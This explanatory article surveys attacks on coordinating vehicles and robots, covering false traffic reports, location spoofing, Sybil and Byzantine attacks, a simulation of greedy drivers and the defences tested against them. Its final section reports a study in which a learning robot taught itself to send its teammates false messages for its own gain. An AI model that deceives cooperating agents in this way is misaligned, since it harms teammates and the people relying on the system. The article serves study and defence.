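# Attacks on coordinating vehicles and robots: greedy agents, false traffic data and spoofed positions

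## How fleets of vehicles and robots depend on one another's reports

A multi-agent cyber-physical system is a group of vehicles, robots or drones that exchange data and use it to decide how to move. Examples include fleets of driverless taxis and drones that divide a search area among themselves. In *How Physicality Enables Trust*, a survey of the security of such systems, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) write that every member has a network connection, a body that interacts with its surroundings, and enough onboard computing power to act on what it receives over the network. Each member is an agent, which *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) defines as anything that perceives its environment and acts without direct or continuous supervision.

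Agents share data because each can observe little on its own. A car's sensors cover the road just ahead, and a drone's camera covers a patch of ground. Pooled reports let an agent respond to conditions in places it has never observed, but they also make it vulnerable. Owoputi and Ray trace one class of vulnerability to agents' reliance on one another's messages to make decisions, and another to the lack, in many such systems, of a central controller that could check who is sending those messages.

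The everyday example is a navigation app. Phones in moving cars send their positions and speeds to a map service, and drivers report crashes or roadworks by hand. The service combines all this into one traffic map and suggests routes, which drivers then follow. The app fits the category only loosely, because a human is driving and can ignore the advice. But most people have used one, and there are public records of its failures.

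### From a report to a movement

The same loop runs in a navigation app and in a fleet of robots:

1. Agents report what they sense, above all where they are.
2. The reports go into a shared picture: a traffic map, a table of vehicle positions, a chart of ground already searched.
3. A planner computes routes or tasks from that picture.
4. The agents move.
5. From their new places they send new reports, and the loop starts again.

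The shared picture may be stored on one central server, as with a map service, or each agent may keep its own copy and update it from its neighbours' messages. In both designs, the picture is the planner's only source of information about the world.

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish the true state of a pickup-and-delivery fleet from the state its routing server perceives. The true state $x_t$ contains the vehicles' real locations at time $t$, the time left on their current trips and the open requests. The perceived state $\hat{x}_t$ contains the same items as the server has received them. An honest vehicle $i$ reports its real location, so $\hat{\nu}_t^i = \nu_t^i$, but an adversarial vehicle may report a different one. The server computes its orders from $\hat{x}_t$, while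 the vehicles carry them out from $x_t$. If a vehicle twenty minutes from a request reports that it is one minute away, the server assigns it the request, and an honest vehicle three minutes away stays idle. The planner has worked correctly, since this assignment is the best one for the reported locations.

Recent failures of Google Maps show how far the later steps can carry an error. According to the State Capital of Wiesbaden's March 2026 press release, *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the app showed a stretch of the A3 motorway as closed for more than half a day. Many drivers left the motorway to find another route, and rush-hour traffic in the city suffered badly. In September 2026 the app wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) relays a BBC report that the suggested detour was a single-lane road, that two-way traffic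 overwhelmed it, and that some drivers had to reverse to get out. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) adds that residents of three villages could not leave their homes.

Nobody has attributed any of these real events to an attacker. DeCourville and Loupia both describe the Scottish case as a software error, and Wiesbaden's press release gives no cause. The events are therefore evidence for only one part of the loop, in which incorrect information causes a real traffic jam. Showing that an outsider can introduce that information requires separate evidence.

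At the fifth step, new reports may correct the error or hide it. Any car still driving at full speed along the "closed" road contradicts the closure, but a road that most drivers have abandoned presumably produces few new reports. The jam on the Scottish detour was real, so reports of slow traffic there would have been true and would not have exposed the error.

### Faulty, greedy and malicious agents

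Gil and colleagues divide false data into faulty data, which broken equipment or software produces unintentionally, and adversarial data, whose values an agent picks strategically to harm the system.

A driver who invents a traffic jam to keep other cars off a favourite short cut fits neither description. The false report is deliberate, yet the driver has no wish to harm the system and would be content for it to work well everywhere else. Francos and colleagues leave room for this case when they list selfish agents beside malfunctioning and compromised ones. The usual word is greedy: a greedy agent pursues its own benefit and disregards the cost to others. A malicious agent aims at the harm itself and will accept a cost to bring it about. (For a machine, these words describe the aims of whoever owns, programs or has taken over the device.)

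A server may be unable to tell a faulty sender from a greedy or malicious one. A taxi with a broken receiver, a taxi whose owner wants the best fares and a taxi under an attacker's control can all send the same wrong coordinates, and the server will misdirect the same vehicles. The three react differently to a defence. A broken sensor does not adapt, so a simple plausibility check can often catch its errors. A greedy agent has a reason to stop once false reports no longer benefit it. A malicious agent may study the check, keep its reports just within the limits and continue even at a loss. A defence that works against one may therefore do little against another, so security papers begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, control and want.

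### Four types of attack

Gil and colleagues sort the deliberate attacks on such systems into four types. The simplest is misinformation, in which an agent sends false data about the conditions it reports on, such as a nonexistent traffic jam or a wrong temperature. In location spoofing, the false data is an agent's position or heading. In a man-in-the-middle attack, a hidden relay between two honest agents can read, alter, replace or drop their messages while the link appears direct to both. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many fake participants and so gains the influence of a large group.

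The list leaves out jamming, which blocks a radio link with noise, because jamming usually deprives the system of data, while the four on the list feed it wrong data.

An attacker can easily combine these types of attack. Every participant in a navigation app has to report a position, so an attacker who invents a hundred cars must also invent their positions, and can then use the fake cars to report a false traffic jam. Gil and colleagues use this combination as their worked example of an attack on navigation.

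Damage can also spread beyond the agent that was attacked first. Owoputi and Ray cite a mathematical analysis by Mustafa and Modares in which an attack on one agent degrades intact agents that its messages can reach. They also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues in which man-in-the-middle attacks readily broke up a group of robots moving in formation.

### One lie for everyone, or a different lie for each

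When there is no central server, a dishonest agent can also choose whether to broadcast one false value to all its neighbours or send each a different one. Computer scientists call an agent that sends different values Byzantine. Gil and colleagues reserve "malicious" for an agent that broadcasts a single false value, though they note that usage varies between fields. "Broadcast lie" is a clearer term for this behaviour.

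In an invented example, three honest robots with headings of 88, 90 and 92 degrees want to agree on one. Each averages its own heading with the values it receives from the other two and from a dishonest fourth robot. If the fourth robot broadcasts 130, all three compute 100, so they agree on a heading that is ten degrees wrong. If it sends 130 to the first, 90 to the second and 50 to the third, they compute 100, 90 and 80. These Byzantine lies prevent agreement and leave the robots twenty degrees apart, when they began only four degrees apart. The Byzantine sender runs an extra risk, because honest neighbours who compare the values they received from it will find a contradiction, which they would not find after a broadcast.

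One family of defences discards extreme values before averaging. In the example, each robot could drop the highest and lowest of its four values. All three would then end up at 91 degrees under the broadcast lie, and at 91, 90 and 89 under the Byzantine lies. No robot has to work out which of the others is dishonest. Gil and colleagues would call this resilience, the ability to overcome an attack once it has begun, rather than security, the ability to detect or prevent one.

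But *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) points out that such methods assume the number of attackers stays below a known limit. A Sybil attack, which adds fake identities, can easily break that limit. If the dishonest robot invents a single companion that also sends 130, each honest robot, still dropping one value at either end, arrives at 104 degrees. That result is worse than when the dishonest robot broadcast its lie to robots with no defence.

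### Two ways to falsify a position

Most outdoor agents get their position from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. With a perfect clock, the receiver would need only three distances to fix its position. Its clock is cheap and imperfect, so it uses a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error. The receiver transmits nothing, and the signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres.

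Location spoofing takes two forms. In one, because the real signal is faint, an outsider can transmit a stronger counterfeit, and an honest agent's receiver computes a false position from it. In the other, a dishonest agent computes its position correctly but reports a different one.

Gil and colleagues use one name for both deceived receivers and deliberate misreporting, which may look alike on the server's map but have different effects. An agent with a deceived receiver steers by the false position, so it may fly off course or into something, and it also unknowingly passes the error on. An agent that merely misreports its position can still navigate correctly and go where its operator wants, and the harm falls on whoever plans around the false report. A deceived agent can help with its own defence, for instance by comparing the satellite position with its other sensors. The operator of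 a misreporting agent has no interest in helping, so the evidence against it has to come from outside.

### What a signature proves, and how little time there is

Cryptography is the standard protection for messages. Owoputi and Ray distinguish two of its guarantees. Authentication means that each agent is what it claims to be, and integrity means that nobody has changed a message since its sender produced it. Digital signatures can provide both, which exposes a man-in-the-middle who alters messages and makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a member of the fleet.

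Authentication does not show that a report is true. A greedy driver's report of an invented traffic jam carries a valid signature, as do the position that an honest drone computes from counterfeit satellite signals and the reading of a broken sensor. Gil and colleagues write that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness" and argue that trust in machines acting in the physical world has to depend on behaviour as well as identity. Francos and colleagues assume in their threat model that every adversarial vehicle has one unique, unchangeable identity and cannot create Sybil identities, which is about as much as authentication could provide. Those vehicles can still report false positions and refuse to serve the passengers whom the server assigns to them.

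Checking a report takes time because it requires a second source. Map services often use other drivers as that source. Google Maps prompts users to confirm a reported hazard and normally lets the report expire if nobody does, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*. In October 2026, old alerts in some areas failed to expire and stayed on the map for hours or days. A comparison with other services can also expose an error. When Google Maps showed false motorway closures across Germany in May 2025, Apple Maps, Waze and the traffic bulletins all showed free-flowing roads, according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. Many drivers had already diverted to smaller roads and jammed them. After the A3 closure, Wiesbaden's head of transport demanded that such errors be corrected within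 minutes rather than hours.

A driverless fleet can't wait even minutes to confirm a report, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres every second. A planner that holds back a warning until someone has confirmed it may hold back a true one. Gil and colleagues warn that cryptography can also be too slow, because the exchange of messages needed to authenticate a partner may not fit the time limits on direct links between vehicles, drones or robots.

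The planner can instead act on reports immediately and record which tasks the vehicles complete. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) argues for judging a system by its completed tasks when agents can't be relied on to carry out their orders. Francos and colleagues combine task-completion evidence with a trust value, which estimates how reliable a reported position is, and remove a vehicle from planning once the evidence against it is strong enough. A missed pickup is harder to explain away than an odd coordinate, but the server can detect it only after it has sent the vehicle and a passenger has waited.

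## Drivers who report false congestion to clear their own route

Greedy drivers are the mildest of the five classes of attacker that Parno and Perrig, in *Challenges in Securing Vehicular Networks* (2005), expected to find in a network of communicating cars. The other four are snoops, pranksters, corrupt insiders in the car industry and malicious attackers. In Parno and Perrig's example, a greedy driver tells nearby cars that there is heavy congestion ahead, so that they turn off and leave the road clear. (Some security papers use the word differently. In *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026), a "greedy behaviour attack" means hogging the bandwidth of a radio channel.)

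In the traffic application that Parno and Perrig considered, cars detect congestion without a map service. Each car counts the cars around it by short-range radio and, when there are too many or they move too slowly, passes the count to cars approaching the spot. Parno and Perrig expected most drivers to be honest, partly because few people feel comfortable tinkering with their cars, and hoped that honest reports would outweigh false ones. They were less hopeful about reputation scores, because two passing cars may be in radio range for only a few seconds and are unlikely to meet again. A driver therefore rarely gets a second report by which to judge the sender.

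*On Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks with Car-to-Car Gossiping* (Kraus, Lin and Shavitt, 2008) used a computer simulation to measure how much a greedy driver would gain. The work predates the spread of navigation apps, but it is unusually explicit about what the lying driver does and who is worse off as a result.

### The simulated city and the liar's rule

The simulation represents a city centre with 50 junctions and 150 main roads. Each road has a weight, the time it takes to drive along it, which changes with the traffic. Every car has a start and a destination and takes the path it calculates to be quickest. Eighty per cent of the cars get traffic data only from the roads they drive on. The other 20 per cent, the sharers ("gossip agents" in the paper), also exchange data by radio, but only when two of them pass each other or are at the same junction. A sharer stores the latest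 weight it has for each road. When its data changes, it randomly either recalculates its route or keeps its current one.

One run covers six hours, in which about 70,000 cars pass through the city, with some 3,500 there at any one time. Kraus and colleagues ran six of these in a row. The same cars repeat the same trips in every run and keep the data they collected earlier, like commuters in a working week. Each experiment consists of 25 such simulations, five for each of five traffic patterns.

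The choice of 20 per cent comes from earlier work with the same simulator. Kraus, Parshani and Shavitt found in *A Study on Gossiping in Transportation Networks* that information spreads faster when more cars share it, but that the routes of those cars can get worse, because they congest a clear road if too many of them hear about it.

The liar is a sharer with altered software, which follows a fixed rule:

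1. It calculates the shortest path from its start to its destination.
2. For roads that are not on this path, it passes on true data, as an honest sharer would.
3. For each road on the path that it has not yet driven, it reports a random travel time above the average for the network.
4. It ignores every report of heavy traffic that it receives, so that neither its own lies nor other liars' can divert it. It still accepts reports of clear roads.

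A liar could also report parallel roads as clear, to draw cars away from its own. Kraus and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the cars that took those roads would soon find the traffic there and report it. A false report of a jam is harder to expose, because cars that act on it avoid the road.

### Why the lie must travel ahead of the liar

Kraus and colleagues report each result as a car's journey time with liars in the network divided by its journey time without them. A trip that takes 60 minutes instead of 50 scores 1.20. They regard changes of up to 3 per cent in either direction as small.

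In the first experiment, six liars had the same start and destination. One road on their route was partly blocked and let one car through about every 30 seconds.

| Group | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Trip 5 | Trip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 1.38 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Honest sharers on the same route | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Other honest sharers | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
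| Cars outside the network | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The liars lost badly on the first trip, partly because their lies did not reach the cars ahead of them, the only ones whose departure would have helped. A liar talks to the cars it passes and to those at its junctions. An oncoming car that hears of the false jam carries the news back the way the liar came, and may turn away drivers who are already behind the liar. Several liars also drove into the real blockage because they ignored all reports of heavy traffic, including the true ones.

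By the second trip, the honest sharers had the false figures in memory when they set out, and many avoided the route. The six liars saved 5 per cent, a statistically significant gain. But the diverted cars filled other roads, and as the network became more congested, the liars ran into jams that an honest sharer would have avoided. From the fourth trip on, Kraus and colleagues found no significant difference between the liars' journeys and those the same cars would have had without lying. By then, the lies had nearly doubled the journey lengths of the honest sharers on the route.

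If the lie helps whoever comes later, a driver might lie for someone else. Kraus and colleagues give the example of a husband who clears the road for his wife. They simulated one liar and one beneficiary who set off later from the same place and ignored reports of heavy traffic. The beneficiary scored 1.10 on the first trip and between 1.03 and 1.09 on the next four, where lower is better. The beneficiary gained only on the sixth trip, with a score of 0.92, and there was no significant gain over all six trips. The score for honest sharers on the route rose to 1.39.

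These delays are specific to car-to-car radio. A central map service sends a report to all its users at once, including those ahead of the sender, so a false report could affect them even on the first trip.

### One liar gains and many do not

Kraus and colleagues then picked liars at random, so each had its own route and lied only about that route. The table gives averages over all six trips.

| Group | 1 liar | 8 liars | 16 liars | 32 liars | 50 liars | 100 liars |
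|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Honest sharers | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| Cars outside the network | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.27 |

A lone liar saved about 2 per cent, which is statistically significant but within the range that Kraus and colleagues call small. Its route was emptier and traffic elsewhere flowed as usual, so it lost little by ignoring jam reports. When there are many liars, each one drives through a city that the others have disrupted. Honest cars that leave one liar's route presumably end up on another's, and the liars get no warning of this because they ignore jam reports.

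Lying harms honest sharers far more than it helps or harms the liars. Thirty-two liars, well under 1 per cent of the sharers, made honest sharers' journeys more than twice as long. With more than 64 liars, those journeys become slightly shorter. Kraus and colleagues explain that so many roads then have a falsely high weight that they all look alike, so honest cars sometimes choose one that is clear.

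The exact sizes may not be reliable. *On the Benefits of Cheating by Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks* (Lin, Kraus and Shavitt, 2007), the conference version of the same study, gives 2.46 for honest sharers with 32 liars, while the later paper gives 2.13, although the figures for the liars and for cars outside the network are identical in both. The figures for cars outside the network are also odd. These cars can't receive the false reports, so it is hard to see how a single liar could slow them all by 6 per cent. Their figure also stays at 1.05 or 1.06 in later tests where a defence has removed almost all the harm to honest sharers. Some of their delay probably comes from the simulation itself, in which case 1.25 overestimates the effect of 32 liars on them.

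Kraus and colleagues used the same runs to model malicious agents, such as vandals, who don't mind losing time themselves. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these agents did less harm when they all lied about the same 13 main roads than when they lied about their own routes. Honest sharers averaged about 1.07, against about 1.7 in the original scenario. The liars were not driving on those 13 roads, so the false data took longer to reach the cars about to use them and was often too old to count when it arrived. Greedy drivers do more harm because they spread false data near the roads it describes.

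### A game that ends with nobody listening

In runs with real jams, liars who ignored all reports of heavy traffic did better than liars who believed them. Honest cars could also ignore the reports, so Kraus and colleagues studied what would happen using a two-player game, in which one player stands for all the liars and the other for all the honest sharers.

Let $T_{avg}$ be the average time to drive a road and $T_{max}$ the longest possible time. The liar chooses a time $T_s$ to report. The honest player chooses a threshold $T_g$ and ignores every report at or above it. Both numbers lie between $T_{avg}$ and $T_{max}$. The payoffs are

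$$u^s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_s \ge T_g \\ T_s - T_{avg} + 1 & \text{if } T_s < T_g \end{cases}
\qquad
u^g = \begin{cases} T_g - T_{avg} & \text{if } T_s \ge T_g \\ T_s - T_g & \text{if } T_s < T_g \end{cases}$$

where $u^s$ is the liar's and $u^g$ the honest player's. A lie at or above the threshold earns the liar nothing. A lie below it gets through, and earns more the bigger it is. The honest player does best with a high threshold that still shuts the lie out, and loses points when the lie gets in.

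Suppose the average is 5 minutes, the maximum is 10, and both players choose whole minutes. If the honest player sets the threshold at 10, the liar's best report is 9, which earns the liar 5 points while the honest player loses 1. The honest player does better by lowering the threshold to 9, which blocks the lie and earns 4 points. The liar then reports 8, the honest player lowers the threshold to 8, and so on down to 5. The process stops there, with both players scoring zero, because the liar can't get a lie through by reporting below 5 and the honest player would lose by raising the threshold again.

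Kraus and colleagues prove that $(T_{avg}, T_{avg})$ is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the two values are equal but higher, the liar gains by going one lower. If they differ, the honest player gains by moving the threshold to the liar's number. In the equilibrium, honest cars discard every report of a road that is average or slower, so they can no longer learn of a jam from one another, which was the purpose of sharing.

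Kraus and colleagues caution that the game gives the two groups equal weight, though liars were far rarer in the simulation. It also leaves out how news spreads and ages, and it assumes that everyone knows the average travel time for each road. They add that people often fail to play equilibrium strategies, and they present the collapse as an extreme case and a guide to what a designer has to prevent.

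The result depends heavily on how the payoffs are defined. If the liar reports 6 minutes, the honest player scores −2 with a threshold of 8 and −4 with a threshold of 10. The same lie is accepted in both cases, and the higher threshold also lets in more true warnings, yet it scores worse. Under this formula, the honest player gains from being open to true warnings only when no lie gets through.

The outcome depends heavily on this. Suppose the honest player instead keeps the value of true warnings, $T_g - T_{avg}$, in every case, but loses a fixed amount $c$ whenever it accepts a lie. With the same numbers as before, and the liar reporting 9, a threshold of 10 now earns $5 - c$ and a threshold of 9 earns 4. If $c$ is no more than 1, the honest player stays at 10, the liar stays at 9, and they keep sharing warnings, some of them false. If $c$ is 5 or more, accepting a lie loses at least as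 much as all the true warnings are worth, and sharing collapses again. For values in between, the players never settle, because the honest player lowers the threshold for a while, then misses too many true warnings and raises it again.

The collapse follows when lies do a lot of harm relative to the value of the warnings they are mixed with. Having few liars doesn't guarantee against it, given the effect 32 of them had in the simulation. Honest cars only need to reduce the harm a lie does when it arrives, without identifying every liar. Inspection is another way to change the game. In *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018), vehicles may misstate their priority to a highway operator, but the operator can inspect them, an option the honest player here lacks.

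### Believing one's own eyes first

The main defence that Kraus and colleagues tested changes how honest cars store traffic reports. Each car that shares data keeps a short history for every road, with three entries in most tests. It marks its own observations as true and reports from others as unknown. A report can never replace an observation, even if the report is newer. Each source gets at most one entry per road, so a liar can't fill the history by sending repeated reports. When the car needs a figure for a road, it uses its latest entry marked true. If it has none, it averages the entries and picks the one nearest the average.

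The defence worked very well against the six liars on one route. On the sixth trip, honest sharers on the route scored 1.03, compared with 2.02 without the defence. The liars scored between 0.99 and 1.09, so a greedy driver would have had little reason to keep lying.

The second defence adds trusted vehicles, such as ambulances and police cars, whose reports count as true. It assumes that cryptography stops anyone else from impersonating them. With 1 per cent of the sharers trusted, the score on the sixth trip was 1.02. The history had already removed nearly all the harm, so the trusted vehicles had almost nothing left to correct.

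The evidence that keeping a history protects honest drivers from larger numbers of liars is weaker than it looks. Kraus and colleagues compare 2.13, the journey score of honest sharers facing 32 liars without a defence, with 1.00 for those who kept a history of three entries. But the liars in the undefended case lied about their own routes, while those in the defended case all lied about the same 13 main roads. Even without a defence, lies about the main roads had raised the honest sharers' score to only about 1.07. The six-liar experiment is better evidence that the history works, because it used the same lie in both conditions.

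The history probably has a drawback as well, because a driver who found a road clear yesterday will trust that observation over a true report of a crash there this morning. Kraus and colleagues give no figures for this effect when the jams are real and nobody lies. Trusted vehicles might be useful there, since their reports can replace a driver's own outdated observation.

A group of liars could work together to fill all the entries. Kraus and colleagues model this as another game, in which the liars choose the size of their coalition and the honest cars choose the length of their history. The side with the larger number wins, but each side's score falls as its own number grows, so each wants to be just one ahead of the other. Both keep raising their numbers until they reach the maximum, where both score zero and sharing is again inefficient.

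The simulated coalitions achieved much less. Kraus and colleagues grouped 32 or 100 malicious cars into teams that drove the same route at about the same time. Teams of four, facing a history with three entries, lengthened honest drivers' journeys by 1 or 2 per cent. Teams of two, facing a history with one entry, lengthened them by 3 or 4 per cent. Fresh data from other cars soon pushed the false entries out. However, these teams lied about the 13 main roads and not about the route they were driving, which is the more harmful lie. Kraus and colleagues expect the history to hold against coalitions that lie about their own route too. Their result for six liars on one route, who outnumbered the three entries, gives this some support, but they did not test coordinated teams that lie this way.

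Limiting each source to one entry requires telling sources apart, which conflicts with drivers' privacy. Parno and Perrig had already pointed out that a car carrying a year's supply of anonymous keys could use them as separate identities in a Sybil attack. They suggested roadside devices that give a car a new temporary identity as it passes and let the old one expire soon afterwards. This makes the driver hard to track and leaves few identities to use at once.

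### Selfish cars in recent work

Most later defences try to score how trustworthy the sender is, which Parno and Perrig doubted was possible. *IPEK* (2026), a trust scheme for vehicles that report road events, starts from a related difficulty. Most earlier schemes assume a constant flow of messages, but cars report an event only when one occurs, which leaves much less evidence to judge them by. IPEK and all the methods compared with it break down once about a third of the vehicles collude, vouching for one another and discrediting honest cars, so the honest majority that Parno and Perrig hoped for has to be a large one.

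Drivers can also do harm without lying, by failing to check whether a road has cleared. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) studies navigation services that rely on their users to report road conditions. Selfish users take whichever route currently looks shortest. When they strongly believe that a road is hazardous, too few try it, and nobody learns that it has cleared. Li and Duan's mechanism keeps total travel time below twice the best achievable. The paper assumes that users report honestly, but the same reluctance to explore would also leave a false report of congestion uncorrected. A service could expose the false report by sending a few cars to check.

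*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic without false reports. It simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with self-driving cars, which learned by trial and error which of three routes to take. Cars rewarded for their own speed cut their travel time by 4.57 per cent and lengthened the human drivers' by only 0.70 per cent. Cars rewarded only for delaying humans slowed them by 5.43 per cent and themselves by 36.29 per cent. Deliberate obstruction by nearly a third of the traffic thus did far less harm than a few dozen cars sending false reports did in Kraus and colleagues' simulated city. The two simulations differ too much for an exact comparison, but false reports have an obvious advantage over obstruction because one car can influence many others without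 being in their way.

Cars that belong to one operator can pursue a common aim. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) warns that even a modest fleet that minimises its own total travel time may leave human drivers worse off. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes a fleet's aim by the weights it gives to human drivers' travel time and to its own. A selfish fleet gives human drivers' time no weight, and a driver who reports false congestion to clear a route is selfish in this sense. A malicious fleet tries only to increase human drivers' time, while a competitive fleet tries to increase it and reduce its own.

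A planner can also reduce the benefit of lying by asking for less precise information. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026) studies vehicles that report their preferred arrival times to a planner. It measures the incentive to lie as the most that one vehicle could save by reporting a different time when every other vehicle reports truthfully. Asking for a wide time slot instead of an exact minute limits that saving, because a vehicle can't misreport by a few minutes and has to name the wrong slot to lie. Wider slots also make the schedule less efficient, by an amount that grows at most with the square of the slot's width.

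## A robot that learns to mislead its teammates

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), one member of a simulated robot team received rewards only for its own results and learned through practice to send its teammates false information. Nobody had written a rule telling it to lie, as the researchers had for the cars in Kraus and colleagues' simulation.

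### Learning what to do and what to tell

The robots use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its settings so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Each robot sees only the part of a grid around it. A neural network turns this view into a message, a list of numbers, and sends it to every robot within radio range. Each robot combines the messages it receives, and a second network uses the result to choose the robot's next move.

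The robots learn what to do and what to tell one another at the same time. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a message mean. During training, the software calculates how a slight change in one robot's message would change its neighbours' moves, then adjusts the message to increase the reward.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team of robots to cooperate, all using the same settings. They then replaced one robot with a greedy one and trained only that robot, keeping the others' settings fixed. So its teammates kept using messages as they had when every sender was cooperative.

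### Two objectives that leave out honesty

Let $G^i$ be the total reward that robot $i$ collects in a run, with later rewards counting for less. The team's settings are $\theta$ in the first stage and $\theta^c$ once frozen, and the greedy robot's are $\theta^n$. The two stages pursue these objectives, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs:

$$\text{team: } \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} G^i\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{greedy robot: } \max_{\theta^n}\ \mathbb{E}\big[G^n\big] \ \text{ with } \theta^c \text{ fixed}$$

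The first objective includes every robot's reward, while the second includes only one robot's. Neither has a term for whether messages are true, and the second has no reward for harming anyone.

The rule for adjusting the settings shows how lying can pay all the same. The two versions are

$$g_{\text{team}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \sum_j \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi^j(a^j|z)\, A^i(s)\Big] \qquad g_{\text{greedy}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j|z)\, A^n(s)\Big]$$

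Here $\pi^j(a^j|z)$ is the probability that robot $j$ makes move $a^j$ when the robots' observations are $z$, and $A^i(s)$ is how much better robot $i$ did than expected from situation $s$. $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the settings to make the move more likely. The first rule therefore favours moves that turned out well for anyone on the team, while the second favours only those that turned out well for the greedy robot.

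The second rule still adds up the moves of all the robots $j$, including the teammates. The greedy robot can't change its teammates' settings, so it can influence their moves only through its messages. Training strengthens any message that makes a teammate move in a way that suits the greedy robot. It would learn to send true messages if those worked best.

### Three tasks and what the lies cost

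Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this on three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six robots explore a grid of 24 by 24 cells, 40 per cent of which are obstacles. A robot earns a point for entering a cell that no robot has visited.
- **Split coverage.** Six robots start in the left half of a grid and earn points only in the right half, which they reach through a single gap.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen robots in a small warehouse-like grid each have a goal cell, and earn a point for every time step they spend on it. Two robots can't occupy the same cell.

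The table gives the average score per robot over 100 test runs. In the "silent" condition, the greedy robot could not send messages to the others.

| Task and group | Cooperative team | Greedy robot silent | Greedy robot sending | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: cooperative robots | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage: greedy robot | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage: cooperative robots | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
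| Split coverage: greedy robot | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning: cooperative robots | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning: greedy robot | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the greedy robot's score by 128 per cent in coverage, 229 per cent in split coverage and 112 per cent in path planning. Without messages, it did worse than its teammates in all three tasks, so its advantage came from communication rather than better driving.

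In the first coverage task, the cooperative robots' average fell from 67.1 to 45.6, but Blumenkamp and Prorok seem to have calculated the first figure by dividing the cooperative team's total by five instead of six. Six robots averaging 67.1 would have visited 403 cells, and the grid has only about 346 free ones. The split task has the same problem, because six times 52.9 is 317 and half the grid has 288 cells. Five times 52.9 is 264.5, which is within a point of the whole team's total in each of the other three conditions. The silent condition gives a fairer comparison for the first task, since there are five cooperative robots and one greedy one both with and without messages. The messages cut the cooperative average from 58.6 to 45.6, or by 22 per cent.

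The messages hardly changed how much ground the team covered in the end. The six robots visited about 339 cells when the greedy robot was silent and 332 when it was sending. Most of its extra points were for cells that a teammate would otherwise have reached. But the test lasted 346 steps, enough for one perfectly efficient robot to visit every cell, so the final total could easily hide a delay. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), a follow-up study with a slightly altered version of the same task, also measured coverage after 58 steps, when six ideal robots would have finished. By then, a cooperative team had covered 71.9 per cent of the free ground and a team with a lying member 44.5 per cent, about the same as robots moving at random. By step 345 the gap was only about five percentage points. In a search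 for a missing person, the delay could matter more than the final coverage.

The loss was larger in path planning. The greedy robot gained 20 steps on its goal, while its fifteen teammates lost 19 steps each, or nearly 290 in total. As with the greedy drivers, the others lost far more from the lies than the liar gained.

### Decoding the messages

The robots' messages are lists of numbers, so nobody can tell by reading one whether it is true. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained a neural network to reconstruct what a robot saw from the message it sent, using 50,000 pairs of views and messages recorded from cooperative robots. Given new messages from cooperative robots, the network produced largely correct maps of the ground each sender had covered. The maps it produced from the greedy robot's messages did not match the ground that robot had covered. In path planning, the greedy robot's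 messages decoded to a false goal.

The mismatch alone would not prove that the messages were misleading, because the greedy robot might have developed its own code in which they were accurate. But its teammates' networks were frozen and still interpreted every message in the old code, so the decoder's output should be close to their interpretation. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder on the information each robot holds after combining its neighbours' messages. This decoder reconstructs the robot's estimate of what the whole team has covered, and the greedy robot's messages made those estimates wrong.

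### Lying when there is something to compete for

Blumenkamp and Prorok found that the deception depended on competition. In another test, they put the greedy robot alone in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other, with the radio link intact. It could still have sent false messages, but they would have been no use because no other robot could take its cells. Both sides scored the same whether or not the greedy robot could send messages.

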